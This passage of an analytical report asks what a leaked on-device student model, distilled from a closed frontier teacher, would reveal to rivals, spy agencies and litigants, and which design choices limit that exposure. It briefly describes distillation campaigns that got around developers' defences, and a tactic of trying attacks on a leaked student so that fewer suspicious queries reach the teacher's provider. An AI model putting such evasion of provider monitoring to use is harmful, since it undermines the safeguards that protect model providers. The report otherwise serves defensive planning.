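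Past distillation campaigns are evidence of what competitors want. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax mainly targeted Claude's reasoning, coding and use of other software. DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning. A small device model would be a poor substitute for Claude in any of these tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company that switches that quickly would probably have little interest in a model distilled from last year's teacher.

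The campaigns can't show whether these companies would also value facts about Claude's construction, because the API doesn't supply them.

Other American developers have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee in February that DeepSeek was using new, disguised methods to get around OpenAI's defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In written testimony that April, Yusuf Mahmood listed Google and xAI among the companies that had accused Chinese developers.

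In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on Chinese companies' large-scale distillation of American models. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They described distillation as the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the data taken from other models.

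The agencies judged distillation's importance by the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These show that the companies thought the outputs were worth a lot of effort, but not how much the outputs improved their models. The advisory dates DeepSeek's campaign for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet its list of targets includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Perhaps the agencies had later versions of R1 and V3 in mind.

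AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters found more evidence of the practice in over 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. So a developer doesn't always need millions of exchanges, and the number of exchanges in a campaign is a poor measure of its value.

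Reuters also reported disagreement about how much distillation helps. A US official said the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both accounts could be biased, since the official works for a government that is restricting China's access to chips, and the other two may want to defend Chinese engineers' reputation.

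Some evidence suggests that losing access to a closed model's outputs hurts competitors. Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but had not done so by the 26th. An anonymous source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same source said that new limits on computing power could delay the model further. This is only one account of one model, but it suggests that Z.AI needs both chips and other models' outputs.

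Whichever side of this argument is right, a leaked student isn't the best source. If the US official is right, the most valuable thing a competitor can get from a teacher is a large supply of its current answers to hard questions. If the other two are right, engineering skill matters more, and the student's file contains only the results of that skill.

### How much algorithmic secrets are worth

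*Lock Down the Labs*, from *Situational Awareness*, makes the strongest case for secrecy. It predicts that the secrets behind artificial general intelligence will become the United States' most important defence secrets, and compares them to the blueprints of a stealth bomber. The secrets it has in mind are breakthroughs that would let another country build such a system. A tokenizer or a set of sample refusals falls far short of that, though a leaked student could in principle contain signs of a breakthrough.

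Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much developers' private methods contribute. They collected the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They then fitted the formula

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log c + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon$$

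where y is a model's score and c is the compute used to train it. The term δ_t captures progress shared by the whole field in each period, ν_j captures the advantage of developer j, and ε is whatever remains for the individual model. Ten times as much compute raised the left-hand side by 0.79. So a developer with an advantage of 0.79 does as well as a developer without one that uses ten times the compute.

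Compute accounted for most of the top model's performance, 77% in the first period and 88% in the last. The compute behind the top model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over that time, while shared progress was equivalent to only 7.5 times more compute. Developers' private advantages mattered much more for smaller models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others.

Because device models are small, a leaked student might contain valuable secrets, though mostly about making small models. Mertens and colleagues also count access to a good teacher as one possible source of a developer's advantage. Their measure of compute covers only a model's own training, so a student looks very efficient when its teacher's compute is left out. A competitor couldn't copy the advantage of having a good teacher by reading the student's file.

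The same study also found large differences within companies. After allowing for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Some of this gap may reflect specialisation, but it is another reason not to assume that a student and its teacher have the same recipe.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without individual techniques and measured how much more compute the worse version needed to reach the same loss. They tested activation functions (simple operations inside each layer), ways of encoding a token's position, normalisation, learning-rate schedules (how the size of training updates changes over time) and optimisers, none of which more than doubled efficiency. The gains also overlapped. Combining these techniques with the switch from the LSTM,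 an older design, to the transformer used in today's language models made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7.

A leaked student model's file and configuration would show the first three of those techniques, and open models already show them. The file wouldn't necessarily show the learning-rate schedule or the optimiser.

The transformer and a better balance between model size and training data brought the largest gains, together accounting for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale. Researchers published both ideas. But the study extrapolates from models with at most 29 million parameters and covers a period when leading companies shared more of their work. It also provides little evidence about post-training, where many of the current secrets probably are.

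The benefit of both ideas grows with the amount of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates an extreme version of this with a simple model:

$$K = \min(A, T)\times T$$

Suppose capability is K = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, all in arbitrary units, and a leak could raise A from 10 to 100. The capability of a developer with 100 units of compute rises from 10 × 100 = 1,000 to 100 × 100 = 10,000. A developer with 10 units stays at 10 × 10 = 100 because it lacks the compute to use the better algorithms.

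Real techniques don't fit this pattern so neatly, and the paper offers another explanation for it. Developers may have found techniques that work best at large scale because they were building larger and larger models. If so, there may be good techniques for small budgets that few people have looked for.

### A frontier rival

A company with a comparable model and plenty of compute is best able to use a recipe but has the least to learn from it. It would mainly benefit by avoiding failed experiments.

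Suppose a rival is considering eight data mixtures, only one of which works well, and each trial costs $500,000. If it tests them in random order and stops when it finds the good one, it will need 4.5 trials on average. If a leaked student reliably narrows the choice to four, it will need 2.5 and save $1 million. But suppose there is only a 70% chance that the good mixture is among those four. The rival then needs

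$$0.7 \times 2.5 + 0.3 \times (4 + 2.5) = 3.7$$

trials, and the saving falls to $400,000. If each trial takes two weeks and the rival runs them one at a time, it also saves about 11 days.

Evidence about a teacher's data mixture could easily be less than 70% reliable, because developers often change the mixture for a small model. Rivals might therefore prefer to run their own trials, which also show how each mixture works with their other methods.

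A surprising fact could be worth much more than this example suggests. If analysing the student revealed that a method most researchers had abandoned was working well, rivals could return to it with confidence. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some major innovations, such as reasoning models, are easy to notice from outside. Rivals would often learn of these from the teacher's public release, before anyone had analysed a student.

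### A follower short of chips

A developer with less compute has more to learn from a leading company but is less able to use what it learns. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to use it. In November 2026, Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double from six months to a year or more if it lost access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times. Knowing the layout of an American teacher would do little to shorten that delay.

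Efficiency techniques can make up for some of the missing chips, though. In November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which adds a new design to an existing model of 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says it performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If so, a good design idea can be worth a great deal to a follower, and followers can come up with such ideas without a leak.

A lagging competitor that wants a good phone model rather than a frontier one would benefit most from a leaked student. It could see how a leading company compressed the weights, which features it gave up and how it fitted the model into a phone's memory. But this information is about the student, and losing it would be just as serious if the student had been trained without a teacher.

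Leaks will become more valuable to followers if leading companies publish less. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that smaller developers eventually catch up because they benefit from progress across the whole field. It acknowledges that catching up could take much longer if the leaders kept their innovations to themselves, but would still happen as long as some progress was shared.

### An intelligence service

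An intelligence service can benefit from a leak without building a better model. It may use the leak to learn what another country's companies can do, check what its human sources report or prepare an attack on the teacher. It can also combine clues that would mean little on their own.

Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a company has changed how it trains its teacher. A human source reports the change, and such a report is three times as likely if the change is real. The company's job advertisements and a trace in the leaked student are each twice as likely if it is real. If the clues are independent, the analysts can multiply the odds:

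$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 3$$

Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 75%, compared with 60% without the evidence from the student and 33% with that evidence alone. A small disclosure can therefore help settle a question, though it adds much less if the clues aren't independent. For example, the human source might have heard about the change from someone who had also analysed the student.

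A student also helps in checking a source who might be lying or exaggerating, because the service can repeat the analysis as often as it likes and the company can't feed it false information afterwards.

The student's main advantage over the API may be privacy, because an intelligence service that looked for weaknesses by querying the teacher would risk alerting the provider. An attack that works on the student may also work on the teacher, but the service would have to try it on the teacher to find out. Testing attacks on the student first therefore reduces the number of suspicious queries but doesn't eliminate them.

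States can get a lot from ordinary access to closed models, however. Chinese military researchers have trained domestic AI systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). A state with such access would gain little from a weaker, distilled copy of the same models, unless it needed to work in secret or the provider had cut it off.

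### Litigants and regulators

A publisher that suspects a company of training on its articles needs evidence that will persuade a court, so it can benefit from a leak even without compute or engineers. A long, distinctive passage that the student reproduces word for word could be worth more to the publisher than the teacher's complete architecture.

A rival has little use for the data mixture of a model that a company retired two years ago. That information keeps its value as evidence, though, because a court may still have to decide whether the company was allowed to use the data.

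The student is better evidence about its own training than about the teacher's, so a publisher might sue over the student first. If the court found the claim plausible, the publisher could ask it to order the company to hand over its training records, which might also cover the teacher. A weak statistical test would be less useful, because the company's experts could point out that membership inference on web-scale data is often barely better than guessing. The publisher might also have to defend how it obtained the weights.

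An AI company that suspected a competitor of training a device model on its outputs, in breach of its terms, could use lineage tests on that model to support its case. But false alarms are common enough that the company would probably also need records from its own servers. Anthropic, for example, attributed the three campaigns using account data, network addresses and payment patterns rather than testing the resulting models.

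A regulator may be able to demand training records directly. In that case, a leaked student model would mainly help the regulator to decide which company to investigate and to check whether the company's answers were complete.

A leak can also weaken a developer's legal position. Information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it and others can't readily ascertain it. Courts will soon have to decide how AI tools affect what counts as readily ascertainable, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics*. If an AI model can extract a design detail from a file that the company put on millions of phones, the company may struggle to argue that the detail was secret. It could point to encryption or to a licence that forbids reverse engineering. If that argument failed, competitors could use the detail openly,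 which would make it more valuable to a large company that would never have risked using stolen secrets.

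## Choosing what to change before shipping

A company can't recall a model that is already on people's phones, so it has to limit what a leak would reveal before it finishes building the student. The first choice is the tokenizer, because the company needs one before training starts.

### A different tokenizer

If the student uses a different tokenizer from the teacher's, an observer can't recover the teacher's vocabulary from the student or use that vocabulary to estimate the teacher's data mixture. This helps only if the teacher's tokenizer is secret. The easiest replacement is a public tokenizer, which reveals nothing about the company's data.

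Giving the student a different tokenizer from the teacher's makes soft distillation harder, because the two models' tokens and positions no longer match. Cross-tokenizer distillation methods work around this mismatch, and *CSD* (2026) proposes one.

The December 2025 paper *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* relies on the fact that each merged token joins two earlier ones. Suppose the teacher's vocabulary contains only the letters a and b, while the student's also contains "ab". The student's tokenizer produces a separate "a" only when the next letter isn't b, so the target for that token is

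$$P(\text{token a}) = P_T(\text{a}) - P_T(\text{a, then b})$$

If the teacher starts its text with "a" 50% of the time, including the 30% when it starts with "ab", the student's targets are 0.2 for "a" and 0.3 for "ab". For real vocabularies, the method converts the teacher's predictions to single bytes, then applies the student's merges one at a time. The exact calculation can take exponentially many runs of the teacher, so the researchers skipped unlikely branches.

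One experiment distilled a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model into Gemma-2-2B, using 7,500 school maths problems. The student scored 52.3% before training, 47.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, 53.5% with the best earlier method and 55.6% with the new one. The teacher scored 88.4%. The experiment had no teacher with Gemma's tokenizer, so it doesn't show how much the tokenizer mismatch lowered the student's score.

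In *X-Token*, Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues (2026) found that their fastest method made each training step 26.6% longer than standard distillation, while methods from other groups made it 57% to 790% longer. Their students, based on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged 38.9% and 39.2% on five benchmarks with teachers from other families, and 38.4% with a Llama teacher that shared their tokenizer. But the Llama teacher was much weaker, averaging 46.9% against 66.4% and 63.7% for the others, so the tokenizer mismatch could have cancelled out much of the benefit of a better teacher.

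An average score can also hide a serious failure. An earlier method, GOLD, compares tokens with identical spelling directly and pairs the rest by rank. Llama has single tokens for all 1,100 two- and three-digit numbers, but Qwen writes numbers digit by digit, so none of these tokens had a match. The student scored 2.6% on school maths, compared with 10.3% for one trained without a teacher. Sreenivas and colleagues raised this to 15.5% by linking Llama's "201" to Qwen's "2", "0" and "1", with most of the weight on the first digit. A developer who changes tokenizers should therefore test numbers, code and each supported language separately. Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026) got competitive results by comparing teacher and student byte by byte in *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface*, but they still consider the problem unsolved.

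The developer can check what the change hides by comparing the shipped vocabulary with the teacher's and running data mixture inference on the shipped one. The change doesn't protect against lineage tests that use only the text the student generates.

### Rare vocabulary entries

A developer who keeps the teacher's tokenizer can still remove some of its entries. The researcher who studied gpt-oss used rare tokens as a list of phrases to try on GPT-5, and advised developers to leave uncommon strings out of their vocabularies.

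The simplest way to shrink the student's vocabulary is to cut off the end of the merge list. The teacher's predictions can then be converted exactly and with little computation, because the teacher builds its longer tokens from the ones the student keeps. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, keeping 32,000 of about 151,000 entries. Memory use fell by 12%. After distillation, the model with the smaller vocabulary scored 63.0% on school maths, compared with 63.2% for the one with the full vocabulary. On a programming test, it scored 47.6%, compared with 52.4%.

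This hides obscure names and spam but not the data mixture, because Hayase and colleagues' method needs at most the first 30,000 merges. The developer could also hide the merge order by renumbering the tokens and shipping software that always picks the longest matching token. In Sawada and Goyal's experiment, longest-match tokenization worked about as well as using the merge list. An observer could still recover part of the order, because a token must come later than the pieces it was built from.

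### An intermediate teacher and the choice of targets

Distilling the frontier model into a mid-sized one, and using that to teach the student, makes the frontier model's traces in the student fainter. If the developer already has a suitable mid-sized model, this may save money, because the mid-sized model is cheaper to run over a large training set. The student may lose some rare knowledge, though. The developer can check the result by running lineage tests on the student, with the frontier model, the mid-sized model and several unrelated models as candidate teachers. Even if the tests point to the mid-sized model, some of the frontier model's habits may have survived.

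Soft targets pass on fewer of the rare passages that the teacher memorised than hard targets do, but they reveal how the teacher ranks answers it rarely gives. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) studied teachers that had perfectly memorised a set of inputs and labels, and found that their soft targets can also leak memorised information that was held out of the student's training.

With soft targets, the developer can also change the temperature, T, by dividing every score by T before calculating the probabilities. At T = 2, probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. Borkar and colleagues found that a higher temperature reduced word-for-word memorisation. But they point out that lower temperatures gave better protection against membership inference in Jagielski and colleagues' earlier work, so a developer needs to test for both memorisation and membership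 inference.

### Sensitive records

Keeping private records out of the distillation set takes little effort and works well against word-for-word copying. Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 passages their student had memorised, then distilled a new student from the same teacher, which had trained on all of them. The new student memorised only four passages, none of them among the 706.

Developers can also predict which passages a student will memorise. Borkar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on how well the text compresses and how easily the teacher predicts it. On test data with three non-memorised passages for every memorised one, the classifier found every memorised passage, and 99.4% of the passages it flagged were memorised.

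Memorised passages are much rarer in a real training set than in the test set. The test result implies that the classifier wrongly flags about 0.2% of ordinary passages. In the full set of a million, that would be about 2,000 false alarms on top of the 706 correct flags. Losing 0.3% of the data hardly matters, so the developer can delete everything the classifier flags. However, the classifier needs examples from an earlier student. It also predicts memorisation rather than sensitivity, so the developer should remove private records whether or not it flags them.

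With hard distillation, a private record can also get into the training set through the teacher's answers, so the developer should search those too. Before shipping, the developer can check whether the student completes any private record when given the record's opening, and should count near-copies as completions. Passing this test doesn't rule out the subtler leaks that membership inference detects.

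### Templates, safety data, prompts and filters

Giving the student its own chat template hides the format of the teacher's conversations, and writing new refusal examples for the student hides the teacher's exact wording and some of its policy. Both changes can affect safety, as Budathoki and colleagues found for templates, so the developer has to repeat the safety tests after any change. The developer can use the same prompts to check how closely the student's refusals still match the teacher's.

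Prompts and filters are harder to hide. If the server sends a prompt to the phone each time a feature runs, anyone who controls the phone can read it there. The prompt stays secret only if that step runs on the server, but then the feature won't work offline and the user's text has to leave the device. Chrome's scam detection compromises by splitting the work between the device and the server. Someone outside the team can check this part of the package by listing every readable string in it.

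### Publishing first

A company can also reduce what a leak would reveal by publishing the same information itself. Google did this with the open Gemma 3n, which shares its architecture with the generation of Gemini Nano that followed. Gonzalez and Shivanna described how a model with 8 billion parameters could run in about 3 GB of memory. A leak of that generation of Nano would therefore have revealed little new about its tokenizer or architecture.

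Competitors get this information for free, though, and the company can't withdraw it. An open sibling also makes some tests on the closed student easier. If a company publishes a base model and then privately distills a closed teacher into it, observers have the reference model that the best lineage test needs. If it publishes the model after that distillation instead, comparing the open and closed models reveals much less, but anyone can look for traces of the teacher in the open one.

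A technical report is a more limited option because it can describe the architecture without releasing weights. Apple promised one for its 2026 models.

### Shipping a student through a partner

When another company ships the student, the teacher's owner no longer controls most of these choices, so it has to settle them in the contract. Apple and Google have published very little about their contract. When they announced their collaboration, Apple declined to comment on the terms and Google referred CNBC to the joint statement, according to Daring Fireball (2026). *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* repeats reports that Apple pays $1 billion a year and that the deal is a cloud-computing contract rather than a licence, neither of which the companies had confirmed.

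The Information, citing one person with direct knowledge, reported in March 2026 that Apple has complete access to Gemini in its own data centres and can make device models from it. MacTech's *Apple can now distill Gemini to customize it for Siri* (2026) quotes the report as saying that a student model can learn to imitate Gemini's "internal computations" as well as its answers. If Apple did this, a leaked student could contain information about how Gemini works inside that Gemini's outputs alone don't contain. Subramanya later mentioned only Gemini's outputs, so there is no public confirmation that Apple trained on anything else.

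These are the main points that such a contract should cover:

| What to settle | Why it matters | What is public about Apple and Google |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the partner may train on text, probabilities or internal values, and from which models | It limits what can reach the student | Apple used "outputs from Gemini frontier models"; the type of output and the versions aren't public |
| Which parts the partner may reuse | Reused parts are exact copies | Core Advanced appears to have Gemma 3's vocabulary; the origin of Apple's "common initial foundation" isn't public |
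| Who may name the teacher | It settles the student's lineage | An Apple executive named Gemini; whether Google had to approve this isn't public |
| Who tests the package before release, and what counts as a failure | The partner may not know what the teacher's owner considers secret | Not public |
| Who must report a leak, and how quickly | Both companies may need to respond | Not public |
| Whether the student may teach other models, and what happens when the contract ends | Copies will remain on customers' devices | The collaboration will last several years; the rest isn't public |

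The contract should also cover what employees may say. According to *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, which relies mainly on Bloomberg's reporting, Apple was to get a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters. If that is right, the press revealed a parameter count that nobody could have worked out from a leaked phone model.

### A worked assessment

Suppose a company is building a phone model with 3 billion parameters, a width of 2,560 and 4-bit weights, so the file is about 1.5 GB. The closed teacher has no open sibling, and its tokenizer, which has 150,000 entries, is secret. The company plans to reuse the tokenizer in the student, distill the teacher with soft targets for 20 days, and then fine-tune the student on 500,000 answers written by the teacher, 20,000 of which are based on customer-support chats. It also plans to copy the teacher's chat template and refusals, and to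 store the prompts for an email summariser and a fraud checker on the phone.

Distillation with a public tokenizer would take at least five days longer, assuming the 26.6% overhead applies to a model of this size. By the four-question test, keeping the vocabulary secret probably isn't worth that delay, because knowing it would seldom change a rival's decision. Keeping only the first 32,000 entries is easier. This shrinks the token table from 384 million weights to 82 million and saves about 150 MB, a tenth of the file. The company accepts that the model will be worse at programming, because few people write code on a phone, but it first has to check that the model still works well in smaller languages.

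The company removes all the support chats. It also tests the finished student on a random sample of 3,000 private records from the teacher's training data and finds that it reproduces none of them. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the student has memorised at most about 0.1% of such records. If the teacher trained on 2 million of them, up to 2,000 could be recoverable, so the company should test the most sensitive ones individually.

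The full assessment looks like this:

| Component | Exposed under the original plan | Chosen change | Cost | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | The teacher's whole vocabulary and merge order | Keep 32,000 entries, renumber them and use longest match | Weaker programming, longer token sequences in some languages | Common entries, part of the merge order and a strong clue to lineage |
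| Architecture | The student's exact design | None | None | The same, though it reveals little about the teacher |
| Distilled behaviour | The frontier teacher's style, typical errors and some of its rankings | Use an existing mid-sized model as the teacher, with soft targets | Some lost quality and rare knowledge | The mid-sized model's habits, including some it learned from the frontier model |
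| Fine-tuning data | Near-copies of the teacher's answers and customers' chats | Remove the chats and have the mid-sized model write the other answers | 4% of the examples and some quality | The mid-sized model's answers and possibly a few private records |
| Template and refusals | The teacher's conversation format and parts of its policy | A new template and 5,000 refusals written by staff | About 830 hours of work at ten minutes each, plus new safety tests | The company's policy for phones |
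| Prompts and filters | Instructions for both features and the fraud rules | Move the fraud check to the server | No fraud check offline, and the phone must send data | The email prompt |

The company could save most of the 830 hours by keeping the teacher's refusals, if the teacher is already on sale and anyone can see how it refuses. It should repeat the checks for every update, because someone who keeps the old versions can compare them with the new one.
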